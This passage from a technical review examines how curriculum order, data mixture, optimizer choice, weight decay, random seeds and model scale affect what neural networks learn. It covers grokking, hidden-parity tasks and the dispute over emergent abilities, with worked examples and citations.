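$$Q_\lambda(z) \propto W_\lambda(z)\,P(z), \qquad 0 \le W_\lambda(z) \le 1, \qquad W_1(z) = 1.$$

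A sequence of training distributions $Q_\lambda$ is a curriculum if, as $\lambda$ increases, the weight $W_\lambda(z)$ of each example never falls and the entropy of $Q_\lambda$, a measure of its variety, keeps rising. Hard examples therefore join the easy ones instead of replacing them. Elman's five phases don't meet this definition because the last phase contains no simple sentences.

Bengio and colleagues hypothesized that a curriculum works like a continuation method, which first minimizes a smoothed version of a loss and then gradually restores the detail. The smoothed version would guide the weights towards a good region, so a curriculum could improve the final result as well as the speed of training.

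In one experiment, researchers trained a network with three hidden layers to sort small images into rectangles, ellipses and triangles. It trained first on an easy set of squares, circles and equilateral triangles, then on the full range of shapes. Over 20 seeds, test error was lowest when the easy phase lasted 128 of the 256 allowed passes through the data, the longest easy phase they tried. Networks with a curriculum had trained on more images in total, so the researchers also trained networks on both sets mixed together. These did significantly worse than networks with the best curriculum, so the extra images cannot account for the whole benefit.

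Larger experiments on photographs were less encouraging. In *When Do Curricula Work?*, Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020) trained over 25,000 image classifiers. They rated an image as easy if networks that had not trained on it usually classified it correctly. They then enlarged the training set during training, starting with the easiest images, the hardest images or a random selection. The random selection was a control to separate the effect of the order from the effect of starting with a small training set.

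The team tried 180 growth schedules for each of the three orders on CIFAR-10 and the similar collection CIFAR-100. The best of 180 schedules will look good partly by luck, so they compared it with the best of 180 groups of ordinary runs. No order gave a statistically significant improvement.

Those runs took 35,200 steps, or about 100 passes through the data. With only 1,760 or 352 steps (five passes or one), starting with easy images gave a clear benefit. Starting with easy images also helped when the researchers deliberately mislabelled some of the data, while starting with hard images did not. One likely reason is that mislabelled images look hard, so they come late in training when easy images go first.

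### Learning parity from biased inputs

Networks learn to classify photographs well without a curriculum, so a better order can help only a little. Learning the parity of a hidden subset of bits is a better test of whether order matters, because gradients from uniformly random strings contain almost no information about which bits are in the subset.

Write each bit as $+1$ or $-1$, so that the parity of the hidden bits is their product. Now suppose that each bit is $+1$ with probability $p$ instead of one half. Its average is $\mu = 2p - 1$, and we can write $x_i = \mu + z_i$, where $z_i$ averages zero. For three hidden bits,

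$$x_1x_2x_3 = \mu^3 + \mu^2(z_1+z_2+z_3) + \mu(z_1z_2+z_1z_3+z_2z_3) + z_1z_2z_3.$$

With unbiased bits, $\mu = 0$ and only the last term remains, which gives no information about any single bit. Biasing the bits adds a term for each hidden bit, so a network can find them one at a time. *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (2023) describes this as turning a single product into a staircase, in which simpler terms lead up to the full product.

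By the same algebra, the clue with $k$ hidden bits is a covariance of $\mu^{k-1}(1-\mu^2)$ between each hidden bit and the answer. Every other bit has zero covariance with the answer. With ten hidden bits and $p = 0.95$, each hidden bit's covariance is about 0.07, which is small but easy to detect with enough examples.

*A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities* (2023) reports that fully connected networks trained only on strongly biased strings reach zero training loss but still make many errors on unbiased ones. With 100 bits and $p = 0.95$, a typical biased string contains about five $-1$s and a typical unbiased string about 50, so the training set contains hardly any balanced strings. The paper's curriculum therefore starts with $p$ close to 1 and then moves it to one half, either gradually or in sharp steps.

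The order of training examples can matter even when the data are the same. In *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs*, Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023) compared ordered and unordered training on the same mixture of sparse strings, in which most bits have the same value, and dense ones. The benefit they found therefore can't come from the curriculum supplying biased strings that ordinary training lacks. They proved that, for some such mixtures and parities of enough bits, a two-layer ReLU network learns the parity if it trains on the sparse strings first. If the strings come unordered, no fully connected network can learn it in the same number of steps, even if it is wider or deeper. Both results concern gradient descent with some added noise, and unordered training might still succeed with more steps.

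### Simple examples in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has a similar problem when the reward depends only on the final answer. If the model almost never reaches the answer by sound steps, the reward provides little information about which steps to strengthen. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) proves that what the model learns can depend on whether the training data include simple problems.

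The task's input lists the arrows of two separate chains of $n$ points each, followed by a starting point. The model writes one point after another until it writes the last point of either chain. It earns a reward of 1 if that point is on the same chain as the starting point, and 0 otherwise. The natural method is to follow the arrows one at a time.

A problem is simple if it starts near the end of its chain. The *simplicity mass* for a distance $s$ is the share of training problems that start at most $s$ steps from the end. If 30% of the problems start one, two or three steps from the end, the simplicity mass for distance 3 is 0.3.

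Two theorems describe what happens:

- *With simple problems.* Suppose the simplicity mass for some fixed distance is $c > 0$. After a training time of order $n^2/(c\,\varepsilon^2)$, each step that the model writes follows an arrow forward with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. This holds from every starting point, including ones farther from the end than any in training.
- *Without simple problems.* Suppose every training problem starts more than some fixed fraction of $n$ steps from the end. The model's behaviour then stays within $\varepsilon$ of its starting behaviour for a training time of $\varepsilon^2 e^{\kappa n}$, where $\kappa$ is a positive constant that does not depend on $n$.

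The theorem for simple problems also requires training data with no problems of intermediate difficulty. Ran-Milo and colleagues think this condition comes only from their method of proof, and their experiments worked without it.

The reason for the difference is that an untrained model sometimes jumps to an unrelated point. After a jump, it is equally likely to finish on either chain. If $h$ is the probability of at least one jump and $\bar S$ is the success rate without jumps, the overall success rate is

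$$S = (1-h)\,\bar S + \tfrac{1}{2}h.$$

For a distant starting point, $h$ is close to 1, so the success rate is close to one half however good the other steps are. If the model avoided a jump 80% of the time at each step, it would complete three steps without a jump 51% of the time, but 30 steps only about 0.1% of the time. The gradient from distant starting points is therefore tiny. Short problems provide a usable gradient, and the rule the model learns from them also works on long ones.

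The proof covers a one-layer transformer without softmax, trained with exact gradients. It also assumes that pretraining has already made forward steps somewhat more likely than backward ones, so reinforcement learning strengthens an existing tendency.

The team then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small general-purpose language model, on systems of arithmetic equations. They graded the problems by how much reasoning each one needs and tested the model at level 15:

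| Levels in training | Accuracy at level 15 |
|---|---|
| 15 only | 52.9% |
| 1 to 15, evenly mixed | 96.2% |
| 1 to 10, evenly mixed | 91.6% |

The model that never trained on level-15 problems did far better on them than the model that trained only on them. More training would probably not have closed the gap, because the loss of the model trained only on these hard problems had levelled off. Greater variety does not fully explain the result, because simple problems still helped substantially when the team kept the number of levels, the share of the hardest problems and the amount of training the same. Training only on very simple problems also failed.

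These results concern the mixture of examples, not their order, since neither the theorems nor the experiments require the examples to come in a particular order. If the mixture contains enough simple problems, they provide the useful gradient early in training, which has much the same effect as a curriculum.

### Training the layers in phases

The order in which weights change can also matter. *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (Han and Ghoshdastidar, 2026) studies a one-layer transformer that must decide whether a string contains a particular symbol. Its attention weights determine how much each symbol counts in an average over the string, and its output weights determine how each symbol affects the answer.

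They proved that training fails for some target symbols if it updates only one of these sets of weights, or if it takes one step on the attention weights and then trains the output weights. Training succeeds if it takes one step on the output weights, then one step on the attention weights, and then trains the output weights further. The output weights need the first step because the gradient of the attention weights contains information about the target symbol only after the output weights have begun to single it out.

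With an alphabet of 50 symbols, the attention-first schedule reached 76% accuracy, while the three-phase schedule and ordinary training, which updates all the weights together, both reached 100%. With ordinary training, the network learned all six tasks, and the three-phase schedule matched that on five. On most of the tasks, the output weights moved first in ordinary training as well. The result therefore matters mainly when someone trains parts of a network separately. Han and Ghoshdastidar suggest that fine-tuning only the attention or only the output layer may have fundamental limits.

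### Do language models learn skills in a fixed order?

Large language models may also learn skills in an order that nobody imposed. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) hypothesize that skills emerge during pretraining in a stable order that is similar across models, and that combined skills emerge after the skills they combine. They call this the implicit curriculum hypothesis.

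They designed 91 short tasks. Of these, 53 are simple, such as turning "run" into "running", and 38 chain simple operations, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They tested ten models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion weights, using copies that the developers had saved about every 20 billion tokens during pretraining. They counted a skill as having emerged at the first saved copy with over 80% accuracy.

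The models learned the tasks in a similar order. Copying came early, followed by changing upper and lower case, then word forms, then translation, with harder and combined tasks mostly at the end. Over the 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Amber and Crystal, two models from one project, had a correlation of 0.87 even though Amber trained mainly on natural language and Crystal's data emphasized code.

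The agreement depends heavily on how emergence is defined. When Liu and colleagues instead used the point where a model reached half or 80% of its own best score, the average correlation fell to about 0.5, and for some pairs it was below 0.1. They argue that this relative definition is misleading, because a model that never exceeds 10% on a task would count as having the skill at 5%. That objection is fair, but the 0.81 correlation found with the fixed threshold partly reflects agreement about which tasks are hard. All tasks that a model never masters share last place, so tasks that every model fails raise the correlation without showing anything about the order in which skills are learned.

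In 54 of 76 cases, the combined task emerged no earlier than either of its parts. It emerged before one part in 19 cases and before both in three, all of which involved finding a first letter. Because the saved copies are far apart, some skills that emerged at slightly different times count as simultaneous, and these ties count in favour of the hypothesis.

Liu and colleagues only observed the order of learning, whereas Wu and colleagues tried to change it, using images from CIFAR-10. In ordinary training, similar architectures learned the images in a similar order. Showing the hardest images first made networks learn hard images sooner but did not significantly improve the final classifiers.

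### Faster learning or a different result?

*An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks* (2021) analyses a simplified network that receives a new example at every step, and finds that a curriculum speeds up learning but hardly affects the final performance. The benefit appears only when a few relevant inputs are mixed with many irrelevant ones, as in hidden parity. In this model, starting with hard examples does best only when other settings are poorly chosen. This may explain some of the conflicting findings about curricula, and is a reason to tune the settings separately for each order. Neither side in the dispute over Elman's network did this.

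A difference in speed can still decide what a network learns, because every real training run ends. In Ran-Milo and colleagues' theorem, the delay grows exponentially with the length of the problem, so for long problems, learning slowly is little different in practice from being unable to learn.

The best evidence here that order has a lasting effect comes from Bengio and colleagues' experiment with shapes. They trained networks until the error on held-out images stopped falling, and the networks with a curriculum still ended with lower error. They concluded that the two groups had probably settled in different minima. But their images were simple and artificial, and Wu and colleagues found no such benefit in long training runs on photographs.

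Language-model pretraining usually makes few passes through the data, so it resembles Wu and colleagues' short runs more than their long ones, and a curriculum might help. Wu and colleagues cite GPT-3 and Google's T5 as cases where curricula are standard practice, but their evidence is that both models were trained on unequal proportions of their sources, which is a choice about the mixture of data, not its order. To show that order changes what a language model can eventually do, researchers would have to train on the same text in different orders and continue the unordered run until it stopped improving.

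## How much depends on the optimizer, its settings and the random seed?

Two training runs with the same architecture, dataset and order of examples can still end with different weights if they differ in the optimizer, its settings or the random starting weights. These differences affect how fast a network learns, and sometimes whether it learns a general rule at all.

### What these choices do

Let $w$ be the weights, $g$ the gradient of the loss and $\eta$ the learning rate. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples and takes the step $w \leftarrow w - \eta g$. Other methods modify this step:

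- *Momentum* adds a fraction $\gamma$ of the previous step, so the weights tend to keep moving in the same direction.
- *Adam* keeps two running averages for each weight, $m$ of the gradient and $v$ of its square, and moves the weight by $-\eta\, m/(\sqrt{v}+\epsilon)$. Weights with small gradients then move about as far as weights with large ones. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero.
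- *Weight decay* of strength $\lambda$ multiplies every weight by $1-\eta\lambda$ at each step, which pulls the weights towards zero. AdamW is Adam with this kind of weight decay.

Initialization sets the size of the random starting weights.

Two runs can reach the same loss and still compute different functions, because the training examples rarely determine all the weights. Suppose a network outputs $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and its only training example is the input (1, 2) with target 1. Any weights with $w_1 + 2w_2 = 1$ fit this example. Starting from (0, 0), gradient descent moves the second weight twice as far as the first and ends at (0.2, 0.4), while Adam moves both equally and ends at (⅓, ⅓). If gradient descent starts at (1, 0), the network already fits the example, so the weights never move. All three networks have zero training loss, but they output 0.2, 0.33 and 1 for the new input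 (1, 0).

### Tuning budgets and rankings of optimizers

In two comparisons, from 2017 and 2019, Adam did worse than simpler optimizers on some tasks. Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019), in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, traced these rankings to tuning. They note that some optimizers are special cases of others. Momentum with $\gamma = 0$ is SGD. Adam with a very large $\epsilon$, and a learning rate scaled up to match, behaves like momentum because it divides every weight's step by almost the same number. With full tuning, a more general optimizer can therefore never do worse than its special cases.

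It can with partial tuning. An example is ten steps of training on the loss $\tfrac12x^2 + \tfrac92y^2$, with the weights starting at $x = y = 1$. The table gives the larger of $|x|$ and $|y|$ after the tenth step.

| Learning rate | SGD | Momentum, $\gamma = 0.9$ | Momentum, $\gamma = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.21 |
| 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.78 | 0.02 |

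If a researcher leaves $\gamma$ at the common default of 0.9 and tunes only the learning rate, SGD beats momentum, 0.11 to 0.33. Trying $\gamma = 0.3$ as well reverses the result, and momentum wins, 0.02 to 0.11. Further tuning can't improve SGD's result, because 0.2 is its best possible learning rate on this problem.

Choi's team found the same pattern in real networks. They reproduced the 2017 result, in which Adam had a higher test error than SGD on an image classifier. When they tuned momentum and $\epsilon$ as well as the learning rate, all the optimizers ended with nearly the same error. On two tasks from the 2019 comparison, full tuning put Adam ahead of momentum and momentum ahead of SGD. The best $\epsilon$ varied by ten orders of magnitude across four tasks, although most studies leave it at its default. Even after tuning, Adam needed only 60% as many steps as momentum to reach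 the target error on a transformer language model.

Several papers reported that newer optimizers trained language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) showed that tuning just the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe could double its speed on a model with 100 million weights. Against a well-tuned AdamW, no rival was more than 1.4 times as fast, and the advantage shrank to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion weights. The optimizers' rankings could also reverse late in training, as the learning rate fell.

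### One protocol for 15,625 networks

Training every architecture with the same settings can also distort their rankings, including comparisons of transformers with recurrent networks. NAS-Bench-201 is a public table of accuracies for 15,625 small image classifiers, which researchers use to compare methods of automatic architecture search. Its creators trained every network with the same learning rate and initialization scheme.

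Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Principled Architecture-aware Scaling of Hyperparameters*, derived settings for each architecture from its wiring. They wanted the first training step to change the activations by a similar amount in every network, which gives the rule

$$\eta \propto \frac{1}{q\,\sqrt{\sum_p L_p^3}},$$

where $p$ runs over the paths from input to output, $L_p$ is the number of ReLU layers on a path, and $q$ is the size of the image patch that each unit processes. By this rule, a network with a single path of four layers needs one eighth of the learning rate of a network with one layer.

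The team retrained a random sample of the networks with rescaled learning rates and starting weights. Average accuracy rose by 0.44 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 1.24 on CIFAR-100 and 2.09 on a reduced version of ImageNet, a large photograph collection. The gaps between architectures shrank, and the ranking changed most among the best networks. Some of the change in ranking may be noise, since the best networks had similar accuracy and the team used only three runs for each. But the smaller gaps suggest that part of the original ranking reflected how well each network suited the shared settings.

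### Generalization long after memorization

A network may fit its training data early and generalize only much later. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named this delay in *Grokking*. They trained small transformers on part of a table of results and tested them on the rest. One table covered division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around at 97. When the transformer trained on half of that table, its training accuracy was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps, but its test accuracy took almost a million steps to catch up. Anyone who stopped training at 50,000 steps would have concluded that the network could only memorize.

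The two-weight network above shows how weight decay can produce such a delay. Here the weights start at (1, 0), which fits the training example, and the right output for the new input is 0.2. Gradient descent alone never changes $2w_1 - w_2$, because the training example contains no information about it. Weight decay shrinks this quantity by a factor of $1-\eta\lambda$ per step. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.01$, the output for the new input takes about 2,770 steps to come within 0.05 of the right answer, while the output for the training example stays within 0.002 of its target. With a tenth of the weight decay, it takes ten times as long, and without weight decay the output for the new input never gets that close. With $\lambda = 5$, the network can no longer fit its training example.

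*Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (Kim, 2026) analyses this mechanism for linear models in general and finds that the delay is proportional to $1/(\eta\lambda)$ when weight decay is weak. The delay in networks trained on modular addition followed the predicted scaling. *Omnigrok* (2022) had already reported a similar relation and found that some seeds were consistently slower than others.

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, measured the effect in transformers that learned addition modulo 97, with ten seeds per setting:

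| Weight decay | Runs that generalized | Average step at which they did |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 of 10 | – |
| 0.01 | 0 of 10 | – |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 4,900 |
| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 3,150 |
| 1.0 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 |
| 2.0 | 3 of 10 | 43,667 |
| 5.0 | 0 of 10 | – |

They attribute the results in the first two rows to weight decay too weak for grokking. But those runs lasted only 15,000 steps, and their weights were still shrinking at the end. Extending the line they fitted to the successful runs puts generalization at roughly 120,000 steps for a weight decay of 0.01, so the zero in that row may only mean that training stopped too soon.

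The same paper reports that SGD failed in all five runs and concludes that grokking needs an optimizer such as AdamW. But the team ran SGD with AdamW's learning rate and weight decay, which shrank the weights almost to zero before the network had memorized anything. SGD might succeed with settings tuned for it.

Grokking can also occur without weight decay. Power's million-step run used none, and *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) describes a model in which the delay before generalization persists without it.

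The share of the data used for training matters as much. In one of Power and colleagues' tasks, when the network trained on 25% to 30% of the table, removing 1% of the data lengthened the median delay by 40% to 50%. Five such cuts would make it five to eight times as long. With much more data, training and test accuracy rose nearly together, so there was little delay.

Longer training does not help when there is too little data. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) describes networks that had already generalized and were then trained further on a small part of the data. When that part was below a critical size, the networks lost the ability to generalize, regardless of the strength of weight decay.

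A network that has fitted its training data but fails the test at a fixed stopping point may be slow to generalize, or may never generalize under that training setup. Signs of slowness include weights that are still changing and earlier success with stronger weight decay. Researchers also need to vary the amount of data. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) trained a transformer with about 12,000 weights to compute $ab + cd$ modulo 10. None of the ten runs trained on about 8% of the possible inputs generalized, which looked like a limit of the model, but all five runs trained on 40% did.

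### Equal scores, different rules

Changing only the seed can also change which rule a network learns. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. Every run started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples.

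On ordinary test sentences, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The researchers then tested the models on pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", which use the same words but don't imply each other. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66%, with a mean of 19%, although guessing would give 50%. Most of the models seem to have relied on shared words, which usually works on the ordinary test.

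Some of the variation in test error between seeds comes from the limited size of the test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports fine-tuning a smaller and a larger BERT 1,000 times each on another task. The smaller model's test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs, but the estimate for an unlimited test set was only 0.21. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so most of its variation reflected real differences between the trained models. A range from 0% to 66% is far too wide to be explained by the choice of test examples. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites evidence that McCoy's models that generalized better lie in a separate low region of the loss landscape from those that generalized worse.

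Using the same seed may not guarantee the same outcome. Ootani trained networks on addition modulo 10 from 300 seeds, once with one processor thread and once with four. Changing the number of threads changes only the order in which the computer adds numbers, and so how it rounds them. For 49 seeds, one run generalized and the other did not, though the total number of runs that generalized was similar in the two settings, at 74 and 81. Ootani warns that a single run could mislead in the same way wherever an ability appears abruptly, including in claims that abilities emerge as models get larger.

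### Does the optimizer change the kind of solution?

In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers judge optimizers too much by speed. They say an optimizer also limits which functions a network can learn, out of those its architecture can represent. In one experiment, they trained networks on three scrambled versions of a handwritten-digit task in turn, tuning each optimizer separately and using the same starting weights for all of them. Networks trained with Shampoo, which takes into account how changing one weight affects the gradients of others, forgot less of the earlier tasks than networks trained with SGD or AdamW. The team concedes that rewriting the network's weights in a different form might have the same effects as a new optimizer.

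*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compares SGD with Muon, a recent optimizer that rescales each update so that a weight matrix changes equally in every direction the gradient affects. SGD tends to learn the strongest pattern in the data first and weaker ones later, while Muon learns them together.

In one test, a network had to turn four numbers into four target vectors. It had seven input formats and seven output formats, each with its own layer, and one shared hidden layer. Training covered only 14 of the 49 combinations of formats. Networks trained with SGD and with a simplified Muon both fitted these 14 perfectly, but only the SGD network also gave the right answers for the other 35. The other network had apparently memorized each combination separately.

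Muon sometimes does better than SGD. The team also trained networks on handwritten digits with an extra pixel that gave away the answer, then tested them without that pixel. Networks trained with SGD did better than those trained with Muon when the pixel was faint, because they learned the digit first, but did worse when it was bright.

These tasks are small and artificial, but the effect may not be limited to them. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) reports that networks trained on financial data with different optimizers had equal error but behaved differently. These results do not contradict Choi and colleagues, who compared scores on ordinary test data, where networks that have learned different rules can score similarly. Their guarantee does not apply to the comparison of Muon with SGD, because Muon does not contain SGD as a special case.

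### How many runs does a negative claim need?

Suppose that a fraction $p$ of runs under a given regime would succeed. The chance that $n$ independent runs all fail is $(1-p)^n$. If all $n$ fail, the largest success rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

If every run uses a different random seed and all of them fail, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate is 63% after three runs, 45% after five, 26% after ten and about 10% after thirty. Ruling out a success rate of 1% at the same confidence level takes 299 consecutive failures. Ten failed runs can therefore support the claim that a network usually fails under a training regime, but not that it always does.

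Extra seeds cannot make up for poor settings. In Ootani's experiments on addition modulo 10, 20% of runs succeeded without weight decay, 27% with weight decay of 0.01, 90% at 0.1 and 0% at 1.0. Running a thousand seeds at 1.0 would probably only have measured the failure rate at that setting more precisely, even though the same network usually learns the task at 0.1. When compute is limited, it is better to try many settings with a few seeds each, then run many seeds at the best ones.

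No fixed number of settings is enough for every task. Choi and colleagues ran between 10 and 100 trials per optimizer on each task, and found that fewer than 20 would often have given similar results. They also checked that the best values were not at the edge of the search range, since better values might then lie outside it. This check is impossible when every run fails, so the range should at least include settings under which the same network learns a similar task.

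## Do some capacities appear only at large scale?

When a network fails even with well-tuned settings and many seeds, a larger one may still succeed. As language models get larger, their training loss falls smoothly and fairly predictably, but some skills seem to be missing in small models and appear suddenly in large ones. Researchers have disagreed since 2022 about how many of these jumps are real and what causes them.

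### How a smooth loss can produce a sudden score

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that relates a model's loss to its size and its data. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used form, which in simpler letters is

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{D^{b}},$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are positive constants. More weights shrink the second term and more data shrink the third. $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both.

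The loss measures how well a model predicts single tokens, but many tests require the whole answer to be correct. If a model gets each token right with probability $q$, independently of the others, it gets a ten-token answer right with probability $q^{10}$.

| Probability of each right token | Loss per token | Wrong tokens in ten | Ten-token exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.001 |
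| 0.7 | 0.36 | 3 | 0.03 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.60 |

Suppose each row describes a model ten times larger than the one above it. The loss and the number of wrong tokens fall steadily, but the exact-match score stays near zero for the first two models and then rises sharply. On a test with 100 questions, the smallest model would score exactly zero about nine times in ten.

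### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. The paper collects dozens of examples. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on three-digit addition and subtraction until they reached 13 billion weights, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, models with around 10 billion weights or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

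Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that researchers had created many of these jumps by their choice of metric. They took four GPT-3 models' answers to multiplication and addition problems and counted how many tokens would have to change to make each answer correct. By this measure, performance improved smoothly with size. They also wrote more test questions and found that even the smallest model beat chance when only exact matches counted as correct.

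Multiple-choice tests usually give a point only if the model's first choice is the right option, so a model can assign that option more and more probability without gaining a point. Exact match and this kind of multiple-choice score accounted for over 92% of the emergent abilities identified on BIG-Bench, a suite of more than 200 tasks. Schaeffer and his co-authors also produced jumps deliberately. They trained transformers to classify Omniglot characters, and accuracy rose smoothly with size. When they gave credit only for classifying several characters in a row correctly, the same networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly.

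Wei and colleagues had already found that, on six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answers fell as models grew, even among small models whose scores stayed near chance. They thought metrics were at best an incomplete explanation for the sudden jumps in score, and they could not use the falling loss to predict the model size at which scores would rise.

The reply leaves several cases open. Schaeffer and colleagues say they do not claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities, and they could not query PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla, three large models behind some of the best-known examples. A harsh metric such as exact match is also the right one for some purposes. A person who needs correct sums cannot use one with a wrong digit, so for that person the jump in exact match is real, even though the underlying progress is gradual.

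### Indexing abilities by loss

If a model's loss depends on both size and data, size alone may be the wrong variable to plot scores against. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and used 12 tasks to test copies saved throughout training. When they plotted scores against training loss, the three models fell on the same curve. A small model trained for a long time scored about as well as a large one trained briefly to the same loss.

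Scores on eight tasks improved from the start. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and maths word problems in English and Chinese), every model stayed at chance level until its loss fell to about 2.2.

Du's team checked whether the metric produced the threshold on the two exams. The threshold remained when they measured the probability of the right option. They also tried the Brier score, the squared error of the predicted probabilities, which Schaeffer's team had used to make LaMDA's jumps disappear. The Brier score fell before the threshold, but the model was not necessarily learning any answers. With four options, a model that puts all its confidence in a random one averages 1.5, and a model that gives each option 25% scores 0.75. A model can therefore halve its score just by becoming less confident in its guesses. In Du's experiments, the score stayed at 0.75 or above until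 the loss reached the threshold. The team reports only exact match on the maths problems, so Schaeffer's explanation may still apply there.

A threshold in loss can correspond to a threshold in size for some models but not for others. In an invented example, loss follows the scaling law $L = 1.5 + 1/\sqrt{N} + 1/\sqrt{D}$, in arbitrary units, where $N$ is model size and $D$ is the amount of training data, and an ability appears when the loss falls below 2.2.

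| Size $N$ | Lowest possible loss | Data needed for the ability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | No amount is enough |
| 4 | 2.0 | More than 25 |
| 16 | 1.75 | More than about 5 |

Under this law, the middle model can gain the ability with more data, but the smallest cannot with any amount. If all three models train on only 10 units of data, however, the ability seems to need a size between 4 and 16. Something similar happens with real models. Du and colleagues point out that Meta's 13-billion-weight LLaMA beat the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 on MMLU because it trained on more tokens and better-filtered data.

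Losses can be compared only between models that share a tokenizer and training corpus, because some text is easier to predict than other text. Du's team did not test architectures very different from the standard transformer. They also cite earlier work in which models with the same pretraining loss performed differently after fine-tuning.

### What small experiments can predict

Lourie and colleagues tested how small transformers can be and still follow scaling laws, using models of 4 million to 268 million weights. The result depended mostly on tuning. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they saw no scaling law. With 64 combinations a law appeared, and with 256 it was accurate enough to predict the loss of models several times larger.

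Small models were much harder to tune. At 4 million weights, 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A researcher who tries the same few settings at every size is therefore most likely to miss good settings for the small models, and may mistake the large models' easier tuning for greater capacity.

They then compared two versions of the transformer, one that normalizes activations before each block (pre-norm) and one that normalizes them afterwards (post-norm). When they plotted accuracy on several tasks against loss, both versions fell on one trend, so models with equal loss had similar accuracy. This extends Du's result to a modest change of architecture. The comparison covers models of up to 134 million weights with the same pretraining data. The tasks had to be easy enough for such models to make progress on, such as simple school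 science questions, so the result can't show whether the two versions would acquire a harder skill at the same loss.

Predictions far beyond the tested sizes were unreliable even for the loss. At very large sizes $E$ dominates a scaling law, and separate samples of runs gave very different estimates of it. Post-norm would eventually overtake pre-norm if each version had its own $E$, but pre-norm would stay ahead if they shared one. Some differences between architectures may become visible only with large budgets. Task scores are even harder to predict, and Lourie's team cite an earlier finding that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably.

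### When some seeds succeed and others fail

Most plots of ability against model size use one training run per size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained 200 transformers at each size on addition, using the reversed digits and index hints that Zhou and colleagues had found helpful. They trained the models on sums with up to 35 digits and tested them on sums with 40. At many sizes, the runs either generalized well or did badly, with few in between.

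Suppose that successful runs score 90%, failed runs score 5%, and a fraction $\pi$ of runs succeed. The mean score is

$$0.9\,\pi + 0.05\,(1-\pi).$$

If $\pi$ is 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 at four increasing sizes, the mean rises gradually from 13.5% to 39%, 56% and 81.5%, but the most common result jumps from 5% to 90% between the second size and the third. With only one run per size, a jump may appear between any two sizes, and no run at the second size scores near the mean of 39%. Zhao's team saw this pattern in their data. The typical score jumped at a certain size, while the share of successful runs grew gradually.

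The two groups remained when the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer, so harsh scoring does not explain them.

Networks also needed a minimum size to succeed, but it was well below the size at which most runs succeeded. One-layer networks of any width were perfect on sums of the lengths they had trained on but never generalized to longer ones. Among deeper networks, the smallest that succeeded did so in only a minority of runs, so someone who trained one network at each size would probably have missed those runs and put the minimum too high.

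The evidence from real language models is less direct. Zhao's team took Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open model with half a billion weights, replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random weights, and trained 80 copies on news text mixed with 10% MMLU questions. Some copies scored near 0% on MMLU and the others scored 25% or more. Guessing gives 25%, so the copies near zero had not learned how to answer a multiple-choice question. All the copies of a model three times larger scored at chance or better. This is good evidence that the random seed can determine whether a model learns a format, but the 80 copies shared most of their pretrained weights, and learning a format is a smaller achievement than learning the subject.

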